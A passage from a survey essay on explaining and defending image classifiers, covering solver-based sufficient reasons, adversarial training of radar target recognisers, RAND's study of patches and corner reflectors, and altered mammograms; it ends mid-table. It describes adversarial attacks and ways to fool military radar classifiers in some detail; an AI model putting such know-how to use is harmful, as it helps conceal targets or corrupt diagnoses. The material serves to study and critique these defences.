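Anani and colleagues ran that kind of test, and their results are better evidence for the claim. At the final layer, the two gradient methods had the most certified pixels on the convolutional networks but few on the one transformer, where RISE did well, so the most stable method depends on the network. The network also affects how stable a given method is, since adversarial training made plain gradient maps steadier under random noise. Elangovan and Ting are therefore right that stability isn't a property of the model alone, but it depends on more than the model and the explanation method. The layer, the value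 of K and the type of change all affected the result, and a claim about stability should state them.

They also ask regulators to tie approval to a named attribution method and to require new tests if the manufacturer changes it. This seems sensible, because an update could replace Grad-CAM++ with LayerCAM and alter every heatmap without changing any labels, and accuracy tests would not detect that. Their demand that researchers test at least two methods makes most sense for general claims about a network. A hospital whose software offers only one kind of map mainly needs to know how stable that map is, though a second method could still serve as a warning. If the two maps highlight different parts of the same X-ray, the radiologist has reason to doubt both until somebody has tested which, if either, is faithful to the network.

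## Formal explanations that prove which features are enough

A sufficient reason is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the classifier's label however the other features vary within a stated range. The pixels that Anani and colleagues certified as important do not provide this guarantee. Researchers find sufficient reasons with a solver, a program that either proves a statement about a network or produces a counterexample. The result is a mathematical proof about one input, whereas randomised smoothing gives a statistical certificate.

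### Freeing one feature at a time

Let A be a set of features of an image x, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any feature outside A. The set A is a sufficient reason for the label f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that equals x on A and differs from x by at most ε on each other feature

The set of all features always meets this condition, so researchers look for a minimal reason, one where removing any feature breaks the guarantee. The usual search starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. At each step, a solver checks whether any allowed change to the freed features alters the label. If none does, the latest feature stays free. Otherwise the search fixes it again, and it becomes part of the reason.

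The toy mole classifier has the score 2·x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and the mole sits at (0.6, 0.4). With changes of up to 0.2, the search takes two steps:

1. Free the evenness of the colour, x₂. The worst case is x₂ = 0.6, where the score is 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. This is still positive, so x₂ stays free.
2. Free the irregularity of the border, x₁, as well. At (0.4, 0.6) the score is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the label becomes "benign". The search fixes x₁ again.

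The sufficient reason is x₁ alone, because while the border stays at 0.6, no change of up to 0.2 in the colour can alter the label. The point (0.4, 0.6) is also useful as a counterfactual explanation.

A patient may wonder what is special about 0.6. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces exact values with sets of allowed values. Here any border irregularity above 0.55 would be enough, since 2 × 0.55 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0. "The irregularity is above 0.55" is also easier to discuss with a dermatologist.

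The same search can explain why the system abstains. Under the earlier rule, it abstains on this mole because the score is within 0.35 of zero. Lowering x₂ to 0.2 raises the score to 0.5, and raising x₁ to 0.8 raises it to 0.7. Either change alone would make the system classify the mole, so the sufficient reason for abstaining includes both measurements.

### How adversarial examples yield explanations

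At each step, the solver searches for an adversarial example that does not change the fixed features. If it finds none even with every feature free, the network is robust at ε and the sufficient reason is empty. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) therefore describes a sufficient reason as an irreducible reason for the model not to have an adversarial example within ε.

In the other direction, *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) treats the features that an adversarial example changed as a contrastive explanation, which answers "why not another label?" A sufficient reason must fix at least one feature from every such set, because otherwise an attacker could make all the changes in that set. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that do this, and the same holds with the two kinds of explanation swapped. Ignatiev and colleagues proved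 an early version in 2019 for reasons not tied to a particular input. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) states the result for changes within a fixed distance.

For example, suppose the chest X-ray software labels an image "nodule" and we divide the image into a spot, a rib and the metal letter that marks the left side. An attacker can remove the label by changing the spot along with either the rib or the letter. Changing any one region, or only the rib and the letter, doesn't remove it. Keeping the spot fixed blocks both attacks, so the spot is a sufficient reason for the label. Keeping both the rib and the letter fixed also blocks both attacks, so together they are a second sufficient reason.

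Finding the smallest set this way is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that collecting the attacks first is still often quicker than searching for the smallest reason directly.

The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) draws the further consequence that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some minimal contrastive explanation. An attacker therefore never needs to change a pixel that appears in no sufficient reason. Conversely, some attack could use any given pixel in a published reason, which may concern manufacturers.

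### Digits, traffic signs and a taxiway

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the search to images. It blanks or inverts each pixel, ranks the pixels by how much the network's confidence changes, and tries to free the least sensitive ones first. If the solver, Marabou, can't answer a question within 300 seconds, the pixel stays fixed. The reason may then be larger than necessary, but the proof still holds.

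The main networks were tiny. The one for handwritten digits had three layers of ten neurons and was 92.26% accurate. When pixels could change by up to 5% of the brightness range, its explanations contained 180.6 of the 784 pixels on average and took about three minutes each to compute. A small convolutional network for ten kinds of traffic sign needed 357 of 1,024 pixels and about 14 minutes per explanation, even though pixels could change by only 0.5%.

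Wu and colleagues compared these results with Anchors, a popular method that picks image segments meant to be almost enough to determine the label. Anchors took 13 seconds per digit but selected 494.9 pixels. When they combined each explanation with 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations produced the same label every time. This shows that Anchors gives no guarantee. They report 100% for VeriX, but its proof covers only changes of up to ε, which are much smaller than replacing the background, so the test does not compare the two methods on equal terms.

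Many pixels in the sufficient reasons for digit labels were in the black background. To label a digit "1", the network also has to rule out "8", "5" and "2", so it matters that certain pixels are not white. Unlike a heatmap, a sufficient reason for "no nodule" on the hip patient's X-ray could list the places that had to be free of spots. At a large ε, however, the list might cover most of both lungs.

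The same study also tests a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, using pictures of 27 by 54 pixels from a camera on the right wing. Because the output is a distance, the guarantee is that the estimate moves by no more than a chosen amount. The reasons followed the centre line and a more distant line, and sometimes included the empty area at the bottom of the picture, where the centre line might have been. The proof assumes that the pixels in the reason stay exactly the same. Different weather would change those pixels too, so the proof does not support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that modest changes, such as weather-related differences in brightness, will not compromise taxiing.

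### Smaller reasons from defended networks

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the search with a new version, VeriX+. It ranks pixels by a bound on how much harm a change of ε could do, tests batches of pixels at once, and checks the most likely rival class first. The table shows averages for three convolutional networks, with an ε of 5% for the digits and 1% for the other images.

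| Images | VeriX, pixels | VeriX, seconds | VeriX+, pixels | VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 105.7 | 439 | 100.8 | 42 |
| Traffic signs | 569.0 | 1,898 | 355.8 | 251 |
| Small photographs | 664.8 | 1,617 | 553.5 | 371 |

Even with VeriX+, the average reason for a photograph contained more than half of its 1,024 pixels.

The team also compared an ordinary digit network with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked digits from 23.66% to 82.66%. It also made the reasons smaller, from 177.2 to 128.2 pixels for correctly labelled clean digits. Wu and colleagues think the defended network has learned which pixels carry the key information and so needs fewer of them.

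These averages leave out every digit on which the network was provably robust at ε. Those digits made up 4% of the correctly labelled clean digits for the ordinary network and 52.3% for the defended one, and for each of them the sufficient reason for the label was empty. The software could prove that no change of up to 5% would alter the label, but that does not explain why the network chose "2". To get an explanation, a user would have to choose an ε larger than the defence can withstand, and the solver's queries usually become harder as ε grows.

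A large reason may be a warning that an input was attacked or its label is wrong. For the ordinary network, attacked digits that still got the right label needed 466.3 pixels on average, and clean digits with the wrong label needed 398.9. The researchers trained a simple classifier to spot wrong labels from the size of the reason and the network's confidence. It was right for 82% of digits and 73% of traffic signs in collections where half of the labels were wrong. A reason of 400 pixels is provably sufficient for the network's label, but its size is only statistical evidence that the label is wrong, like the reconstruction error in Watson and Al Moubayed's detector. The study did not test attackers who try to keep the reason small.

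### Guarantees against one dangerous alternative

VeriX protects a label against every other class at once, so the nearest class determines the result even if confusing the two would do little harm. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, argue that the solver's time should go to the most dangerous mistakes. A car that takes a "stop" sign for "no passing" may cause little trouble, but taking it for "60 km/h" could kill someone. Their method, ViTaX, works as follows:

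1. The user gives the current label y, a dangerous alternative t and a limit ε.
2. ViTaX ranks the features by how steeply the score for t changes with each one.
3. It lets the top half of the ranking vary by up to ε and holds everything else fixed. The solver then calculates a lower bound on the score for y and an upper bound on the score for t.
4. If the lower bound for y is above the upper bound for t, ViTaX tries a longer list. If not, it tries a shorter one.
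5. It returns the longest list from the top of the ranking that passes.

Because each test halves the remaining possibilities, a digit with 784 pixels needs only about ten. VeriX may need one for every pixel.

Suppose an army's software divides a drone image into 16 regions and labels it "lorry", when the dangerous alternative is "launcher". If the eight most sensitive regions are free to change by up to ε, the score for "lorry" could drop to 0.4 while the score for "launcher" could rise to 0.5, so the test fails. The test then passes with four regions free, fails with six and passes with five. The last result proves that "launcher" cannot overtake "lorry" even if those five regions change by up to ε.

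The ViTaX proof lets the listed features vary and holds the others fixed, the reverse of a sufficient reason, so its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes a sixth region. In the toy classifier, the border is the sufficient reason for "malignant", but ViTaX returns an empty list at an ε of 0.2 because changing the border alone can make the mole "benign". Wang and colleagues treat an empty list as a sign that the label is fragile and suggest trying a smaller ε.

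They also write that the original classification persists, which is more than the test proves. The test rules out "launcher", but "tank" could still score higher than "lorry". An optional condition would exclude this case too, but they didn't use it in the main experiments because it can be too restrictive when several classes have similar scores.

The main tests used 100 correctly classified images from each of two collections:

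| Measure | Digits, VeriX | Digits, ViTaX | Signs, VeriX | Signs, ViTaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards the alternative ("fidelity") | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Trials without a switch to the alternative (%) | 99 | 97 | 93 | 70 |
| Features listed | 472.3 | 121.5 | 765.0 | 30.6 |
| Seconds per image | 700 | 12 | 1,536 | 47 |

The first row measures how far the worst change to the listed features moves the output towards t. ViTaX picks features for this property, so its lead is not surprising. For the second row, the researchers kept the listed features and replaced the rest with parts of images from class t. On traffic signs, the label switched to t in 30% of the trials, so the 31 or so features that ViTaX listed were often not enough to keep the label from changing.

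The third row is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues count a short list as better because it focuses on the critical area, and 31 features are easier to read than 765. But a short list also gives a weaker guarantee, since it covers changes to only 31 features. The speed comparison is with the original VeriX, and the gap to VeriX+ would probably be smaller.

ViTaX also handled larger digit networks, with up to 693,802 weights, in 55 to 67 seconds per image, but it was tested on only ten images per network. For these networks it used a different solver, CP-Star, which comes from work on probabilistic robustness analysis. The guarantees therefore seem to be statistical, like those of randomised smoothing, and a buyer should ask which kind of guarantee applies.

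The researchers also tried the method on the taxiway pictures. The highlighted pixels lay near the centre line for small shifts in the output and further ahead for larger ones, but the main results include no figures for this test. Neither version of VeriX was tested on medical images, which the researchers still list as future work.

A hospital could use a targeted guarantee, because missing a cancer usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan. It could check whether "nodule" could change to "no finding" and ignore less harmful confusions. But the guarantee applies to whatever label the software has already chosen, even a wrong one. The software labelled the lorry with irrigation pipes a "launcher" from the start. A proof that "launcher" could not become "lorry" might have been sound, but it would have made the captain more confident in the wrong label.

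### Flagging attacks on tree models

Decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests on named features, are easier for solvers to analyze. *Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) uses sufficient reasons for tree models to detect adversarial inputs. Its tool, XReason+, first finds the reasons for the training examples of each class, then records which features appear in them and the typical range of each feature's values. For a new input, it finds the sufficient reason and counts the features in it that are unexpected for the predicted class or outside their usual range. The suspicion score is that count divided by the number of features in the reason.

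Suppose a model labels a network connection "normal", and the reason for that label contains four features. If one of them never appeared in the reasons for normal training traffic and another has an unusually high value, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. A security analyst could look up both features, which makes this score more useful than a distance in a hidden layer.

Jemaa and colleagues tested the tool on records of network traffic with 18 features. Their attack made the model misclassify 2,821 of 8,853 test records, and the detector flagged 1,731 (61.36%) of these. They give no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge from this figure how useful the detector is. The first check may also be weak, because with 18 features and thousands of training records, almost every feature could appear in some reason for each class.

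They also compared their explanations with SHAP values and found an average rank correlation of only 0.14, which they take as evidence that the formal explanations are more correct. The two methods seem more likely to measure different things, since a feature can have a large SHAP value without being necessary for the guarantee.

### The cost of a proof and who can read it

These methods are too slow for hospitals to use on full X-rays today. With an approximate analysis, VeriX took about half an hour per digit on a network with 50,960 simple switching units called ReLUs, and almost two and a half hours per traffic sign on a network with 106,416. Each question about the larger network took 8.54 seconds. An X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so asking one question per pixel at that speed would take about five days, and each question would probably take longer on a larger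 image. Testing pixels in batches reduces the number of questions but doesn't make each one easier. If the software also cleans the image or runs a detector, the solver has to include those steps, or the proof covers only part of the system.

Proponents reply that verification tools have improved greatly in recent years and that approximate solvers still give sound proofs, though their reasons include more features. Wang and colleagues recommend ViTaX mainly for offline analysis and for safety-critical uses that justify the computation. That seems reasonable, since an engineer investigating the lorry strike could wait five days for an answer that the captain needed within twelve seconds.

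Readability may be the harder problem. A radiologist can't do much with 18,000 scattered pixels, even if they are provably enough. Developers could free whole regions instead of single pixels. The minimal reason would then have fewer, more meaningful parts, but it might cover a larger area. The VeriX+ paper lists usefulness to people, as opposed to size, as something still to evaluate, and the ViTaX paper says studies with domain experts are needed.

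### Several reasons for one label

The result also depends on ε, as the toy classifier shows:

| Largest allowed change | Minimal sufficient reason for "malignant" |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Empty |
| From 0.1 to just below 0.15 | Border alone, or colour alone |
| From 0.15 to just below 0.3 | Border alone |
| 0.3 or more | Border and colour |

At 0.12, the reason depends on the order of the search. If the search frees the colour first, the score stays at 0.18 or more, but freeing the border as well can lower it to −0.06, so the border is the reason. If it frees the border first, the score stays at 0.06 or more, and the colour becomes the reason. Both proofs are correct, so a manufacturer could choose the order that gives the more respectable explanation, and a patient who saw only that one could not tell that another existed.

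Wu and colleagues propose a coloured map that shows which pixels become irrelevant as the limit ε shrinks, and leave the user to pick a value that suits the application. On one handwritten "0", every pixel was irrelevant at 1%. To choose among reasons, they suggest treating small size as a rough sign of trustworthiness, because ranking pixels by sensitivity gave smaller and more sensible reasons than a random order. But both reasons in the toy example contain one feature, so they can't be ranked by size. Showing all the minimal reasons would be more honest, and they can be listed using the link with adversarial examples, but a real image could have far too many.

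### Proofs about the wrong cue

A proof that the border is enough for the classifier to answer "malignant" does not show that the mole is malignant. The reversed toy classifier labels the same mole "benign", and at an ε of 0.2 the border alone is also its sufficient reason, with an equally valid proof.

Wu and colleagues reply that formal explanations can reveal that a model uses a wrong cue. They describe a diagnostic model whose informal explanation includes only the patient's skin lesions, even though the model gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions but different skin tones. If a sufficient reason included skin tone, a dermatologist would know that the diagnosis can depend on it.

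This is an advantage over a heatmap, but proving that some features are enough doesn't prove that the network ignores the others. In the X-ray example, the spot is a sufficient reason, and so are the rib and the metal letter together. A radiologist who saw only the first reason would probably be reassured, although the letter can still affect the label when the spot changes too. To show that the network doesn't rely on the letter, an auditor would have to prove that the letter appears in no minimal reason or, equivalently, in no minimal attack. Even then, the result would hold only for that X-ray and that ε.

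## Adversarial training and attribution in radar target recognition

If an attribution map highlights the metal letter on an X-ray, a radiologist can tell at once that something is wrong. Radar images are seldom so easy to check, because their bright and dark patches often look nothing like the objects that caused them. Attribution maps of adversarially trained radar classifiers suggest that the training shifts a network's reliance from the ground around a vehicle to the vehicle itself, but the evidence so far consists of selected examples.

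### What a radar image shows

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes of radio pulses that an aircraft or satellite sends out sideways as it flies. Combining the echoes from many points along its path gives as much detail as a far larger antenna would. SAR works at night and in any weather. Surfaces look bright if they reflect the pulses back to the sensor and dark if they deflect them elsewhere. Vehicles tend to look bright because they have smooth metal surfaces and many right angles, and each casts a dark shadow behind it where the pulses did not reach.

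A small object can appear as a bright patch. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues give the example of a corner reflector, made of three metal plates that meet at right angles. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, the same as a metal sphere about 25 metres across.

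Positions in a radar image can also mislead. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single bridge can appear as several parallel bright lines. Pulses that bounce off more than one surface arrive later than those that return straight from the bridge, so the radar places them farther away. Someone used to photographs would see several narrow bridges. The image also changes with the radar's viewing angle, frequency and other settings.

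According to Zhang and colleagues, a trained analyst can tell military vehicles apart in such images but a layperson probably cannot, which makes it tempting to automate the job. Suppose the captain's drone carried radar, and an attribution map on her screen highlighted three bright dots. They might be the tubes of a launcher, or echoes that bounced between a lorry and the ground. An analyst could compare the dots with reference images taken from the same angle, but the captain couldn't do that in twelve seconds. Plausibility ratings like those the radiologists gave in Aachen would also be harder to obtain and interpret for radar.

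### Five networks under attack

Most research on radar classifiers uses MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on 2,747 of these images and tested them on 2,425 others. They then trained each network further on images attacked by projected gradient descent with an ε of 1/255, or one grey level. The table shows accuracy in per cent on clean images and under a longer version of the same attack, in which the attacker knows the whole network.

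| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 98.9 | 26.3 | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| VGG11 | 98.3 | 7.3 | 97.9 | 82.4 |
| VGG16 | 99.0 | 8.6 | 99.0 | 79.4 |
| ResNet18 | 99.1 | 6.8 | 99.1 | 85.9 |
| ResNet101 | 97.1 | 27.7 | 96.9 | 71.3 |

A change of one grey level per pixel ruined the accuracy of all five ordinary networks. Adversarial training restored most of it and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Larger networks were not more robust. A-ConvNet, a network designed for radar, has about 0.4 million weights, and ResNet101 has 42.5 million. ResNet101 resisted the attack best before adversarial training and worst afterwards. The researchers suspect that this is because they started adversarial training from the ordinary network instead of training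 a new one.

A repeat of the experiment used satellite radar images of three types of ship, which are harder to classify. Accuracy under attack rose from 11–53% to 70–78%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at roughly 80%.

The protection is narrow, however. When the attacker could change each pixel by three grey levels instead of one, the defended networks lost nearly all their resistance. They also did worse than under the one-level attack when the attacker could make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.3, with accuracies on MSTAR between 51% and 62%. Changing all 18,432 values in an image by one grey level gives a length of about 0.53. The shorter change did more damage, presumably because the attacker could concentrate it on the pixels that mattered most.

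### From the ground to the vehicle

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used LRP, which passes the output score backwards through the network, to map what the networks relied on. An ordinary and a defended VGG16 both labelled the same three cargo ships correctly, but the ordinary network's maps gave more weight to the background and the defended network's maps gave more to the ships. When an attack made an ordinary ResNet101 misclassify container ships, its maps highlighted irrelevant background. The defended version still labelled them correctly, and its maps changed little. Examples from MSTAR, including a self-propelled howitzer and an armoured personnel carrier, showed a similar pattern.

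The researchers conclude that adversarial training helps networks learn real features instead of spurious ones. Their examples fit this conclusion but do not establish it, because the researchers do not measure how much of each map falls on the vehicle across the whole test set. They also describe the defended networks differently in two passages, in one as keeping the key bright spots under attack and in the other as turning from bright spots to the wider structure of the target. In both kinds of network, the maps covered only a few of the target's bright spots, although experts in radar recognition usually consider the whole pattern essential.

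The maps are not a reliable sign of an attack either. Some attacked images were mislabeled even though their maps did not change markedly. This was clearest with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the label.

### Whether the background gives the vehicle away

Radar images of vehicles also contain clutter, which is the echoes from the surrounding ground and vegetation. If each type of vehicle in a collection stood on its own patch of ground, a network could learn to recognise the patch. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this if the test images showed the same patches. The usual MSTAR test is also easy because the radar's downward angle differs by only two degrees between the training images (17 degrees) and the test images (15 degrees).

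Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, found signs of such reliance in *PAHD*. They built a classifier that treats each pixel as a point linked to its eight neighbours. It was 99.2% accurate on MSTAR, and it shows a commander the most influential pixels and the probabilities of the leading classes. These pixels lay mainly on the vehicle and its shadow when the label was right, but often in the background when it was wrong. The classifier mistook a BTR-70 personnel carrier for a BMP-2, giving the BMP-2 a probability of 46% and the BTR-70 39%, and the influential pixels were scattered across the ground. It also mistook a T-72 tank for a lighter vehicle, and hardly any of the influential pixels were on the tank.

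The researchers advise commanders not to rely on the classifier alone when it is wrong, but a commander doesn't know when it is wrong. As with the plausible maps of X-rays, she would need to know how often scattered maps accompany right and wrong labels before treating one as a warning. The paper doesn't give those counts.

The two studies' findings also differ on whether networks rely on the background when they label images correctly. In the ship examples from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary network was right while relying heavily on the background, whereas Wijeratne and colleagues associate the background mainly with mistakes. The studies used different networks, images and explanation methods, any of which might explain the disagreement. They give good reason to test for reliance on clutter, but they don't show how common it is.

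Whether adversarial training removes this reliance probably depends on how strong the clutter cue is. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the ground in the training images is on average 0.005 brighter around tanks than around lorries. An ordinary network could use this difference by averaging over thousands of pixels. An attacker with an ε of 1/255, or about 0.004, can darken the ground around every tank and brighten it around every lorry by that amount, which more than closes the gap. Adversarial training would therefore teach the network to ignore the cue.

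If the gap is 0.05, the same attack only narrows it to about 0.042, and the network can still use the cue. The defended network could still classify a vehicle as a tank because the ground around it is bright. It would do so more consistently than before, and its attribution map would hardly change under attack, so the defence would have made its reliance on the wrong cue more stable. Moving the vehicle to a darker field is a far larger change than ε allows, so the defence gives no protection against it.

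The same reasoning may explain why the maps moved to the vehicles. Small changes easily erase faint clutter but not strong echoes from metal. The penalty that makes the maps of adversarially trained networks sparse would also favour a few strong pixels. But a fence or a metal shed beside the vehicle can reflect just as strongly, so the network could still rely on it after adversarial training, as with the metal letter on an X-ray.

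A more direct test would be to cut out each vehicle with its shadow, paste it onto the ground from an image of another class, and classify the new image with both networks. If the ordinary network lost 20 percentage points of accuracy and the defended one lost 3, the defence would have removed most of the reliance on background. The researchers would need to check that the pasted edges were not causing the errors.

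### Nine maps of the same vehicle

The result also depends on how the map is made. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a 2024 study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to six networks. The networks were trained on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle and were 87% to 94% accurate on real images. The team measured the maps' faithfulness by hiding groups of pixels and checking whether the network's output changed in line with the pixels' attribution scores.

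The ranking of the networks changed with the method. MNASNet, one of the smaller networks, had the least faithful maps with most methods but did much better when the method multiplied each pixel's gradient by its brightness. With one method only two networks appeared to have faithful maps, and with another all six did. Plain gradient maps were sparse and easy to read but had low faithfulness for every network. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods and measures. This would also be useful in the studies of clutter, which each relied on a single kind of map.

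They also measured how much of each map fell on the vehicle and how much on its shadow. The large VGG16 network relied mainly on the vehicle, while the difference was less clear for MNASNet. They did not measure the clutter separately, and none of the networks was adversarially trained, so the study cannot settle the question about the defence. The same approach could settle it if researchers used software to outline the vehicle and shadow, treated the rest as background, and compared the share of the map that falls there before and after adversarial training.

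Shadows expose a particular weakness of some methods. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, usually a black image, and gives pixel i the score

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average gradient for that pixel between the baseline and the image

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the image and bᵢ its brightness in the baseline. A pixel in a completely black shadow has xᵢ = bᵢ = 0, so its score is zero even if the network recognises the vehicle entirely by the shape of its shadow. Bauer and colleagues warn about this and suggest three other methods for studying shadows. One of them multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness and so seems to have the same problem, unless the software has rescaled the image so that black is no longer zero.

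### Surrogates and test tools

Armies often buy classifiers from companies that keep the network secret, which rules out any explanation method that needs its gradients. In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at RTX, a weapons and aerospace company, propose training a second network, a surrogate, to imitate the classifier's outputs, and then explaining the surrogate instead.

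The researchers tried a prototype on satellite photographs of aircraft rather than radar images. The surrogate counted an aircraft's engines, and Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, showed which parts of the picture it had responded to. Many heatmaps covered sensible areas such as wings, engines and tails, but others covered a single wing or the edge of the picture. The researchers say that a similar surrogate for counting tail fins did not seem to work. By their description, the engine-counting surrogate learned from the data set's own labels rather than from a secret network's outputs. Its heatmaps therefore show how one network can count engines, but another network may do it differently.

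The paired maps of cargo ships came from two networks of the same design that gave the same correct labels, yet one relied more on the background and the other on the ships. So an ordinary surrogate could match every label of a defended classifier on clean images and still misrepresent what the classifier relied on. It would be safer to train the surrogate on the classifier's outputs for attacked and altered images as well, including images of vehicles moved to new ground. The army would also have to guard the surrogate, since an enemy who stole it could use it to design attacks on the original.

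Like some of the training methods tested on photographs, *XAI-Driven Resilient Image Classification in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) uses explanations as part of the defence. It selects features by their SHAP values to make an aircraft classifier less vulnerable to tampering, although features of the runway, not just of the aircraft, could have high SHAP values.

The Pentagon has paid for more general tools through a programme called Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024), an announcement from one of the contractors, describes two of them. The Explainable AI Toolkit draws saliency maps, and the Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images as a real sensor might, to see whether a model still works. Both are open source, so outsiders can inspect the tools even if they can't inspect the classifiers that the military tests with them.

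Kitware was exploring how to combine the two, so that saliency maps could help explain failures in the robustness tests. An engineer could then find how much blur makes the network label a lorry a "launcher", and which part of the image it relies on when it does. This would test ordinary changes in the image, not an enemy's deliberate ones. The engineer would also need realistic radar simulations, since blurring a photograph is a poor substitute for moving a radar to a new angle.

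### Hiding from the radar

RAND's report casts doubt on whether radar classifiers need a defence against small pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their main reason is that an enemy must break into the military's network to change the pixels of a radar image, and an enemy who has done that can cause worse damage. Without that access, the enemy has to change the scene itself.

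They tested this with cameras by filming a Jeep from a drone. Patterned patches designed to confuse the software reduced detection almost to zero when the team added them digitally. Printed patches worked only below about 100 feet, because the camera could not make out the pattern from higher up. The team estimates that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from a realistic distance. They add that even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would fail about every 3.3 seconds. That figure assumes the failures are evenly spread, but successive frames show nearly the same view, so a patch might work for much longer and then fail several times in a row.

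The team simulated corner reflectors on vehicles from the MSTAR dataset placed in larger scenes. The software's average precision, a score for finding and naming the vehicles correctly, fell from 57% to 32% when each vehicle carried a reflector. Reflectors at random places had no effect. After the team retrained the software on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. They note that a reflector also makes the spot more conspicuous, which may prompt someone to send a camera. Transmitters that send false echoes could hide a vehicle more effectively, but they would also fool a human analyst, so the team does not count them as a weakness of AI.

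This is a strong argument about hiding vehicles from radar, but the retraining result depends on somebody noticing the problem. The report says that how long that takes varies greatly and depends partly on luck. It estimates that developing countermeasures would take days to weeks, and a launcher hidden for a week could do great harm.

The report also argues that such attacks need a lot of knowledge about the target, but its own results and later work weaken this argument. In the report's test on small photographs, an attack with full knowledge of the network cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and an attack with no such knowledge cut it to 18%. *MAS-PD* (2025) describes an attack on radar classifiers that an enemy can design on one network and use against others. It succeeded in about 69% of cases against transformers and 67% against convolutional networks, while earlier methods averaged no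 more than 50% and less than 40%, respectively. Secrecy therefore protects radar classifiers less than RAND suggested. But success on image files does not show that anyone could produce the same changes with metal or paint in a field, so the practical objection still stands.

RAND's finding applies only to attempts to hide targets, and the team left decoys for later work. The error that killed the farm workers was a false identification of a launcher. An enemy might also want to cause such errors, so that operators waste missiles or stop trusting the software. The team was less optimistic about intercepted speech, where attacks on speaker recognition had begun to work over the air, at least in quiet laboratories.

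Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several sensors to guard against attacks on one, since a printed pattern does not fool a radar. They warn against simply taking a majority vote. When an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, two of its three kinds of sensor had failed to identify her correctly. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. A second sensor therefore strengthens the captain's case only if the two are unlikely to fail together.

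If RAND is right about hiding, background clutter may be a better reason than enemy tampering to train radar classifiers adversarially. Vehicles drive from one field to another every day, and their background changes even when no one is trying to fool the software.

### What outsiders can check

Hardly any of this research describes a system that soldiers use. MSTAR dates from the 1990s, and its images show single vehicles, centred and cropped. Zhang and colleagues note that few public radar images show military vehicles in a wider scene, which a classifier in use would have to search. They limited part of their study to intercepted speech, partly to keep the report unclassified. RTX's prototype analysed aircraft in photographs, and in late 2024 Kitware still described wider use of its tools in operational settings as a goal.

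Armies may have run better tests in secret, on thousands of vehicles in dozens of landscapes, but they are not required to publish their weapon reviews, so outsiders cannot check whether they have.

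## Whether explanations help clinicians and operators catch errors

An explanation gives a radiologist or a captain grounds to act only if it helps her accept correct labels and override wrong ones. Experiments have measured how much people trust the software, how well they do when it is right, and how often they notice when it is wrong. Explanations usually raise trust and sometimes help people use good advice, but they seldom help people catch bad advice. None of the experiments on catching errors appears to have used a defended model, so they are only indirect evidence about defended classifiers.

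### Five radiologists and the altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a diagnostic network and human readers on the same attack. They trained the network to recognise breast cancer using 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They also trained generative models to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and to remove it from images with cancer. The network had classified 363 real test images correctly, but it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing a cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one worked in 209 of 319.

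If somebody removes a tumour from an image and the network classifies it as tumour-free, the classification is correct for the image but wrong for the patient. Adversarial training against small pixel changes offers little protection against such edits. A faithful heatmap probably wouldn't reveal them either. If a tumour had been inserted, for example, the heatmap would highlight it, as a radiologist would expect for a real tumour.

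Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were real. They did not see the network's output or any explanation, and nobody asked them for a diagnosis. In the first test, half of the 436 images were fake. The readers then studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its fake counterpart and the difference between the two, before taking a second test with 440 new images, half of them fake. The table gives the percentage of each kind of image they identified correctly.

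| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
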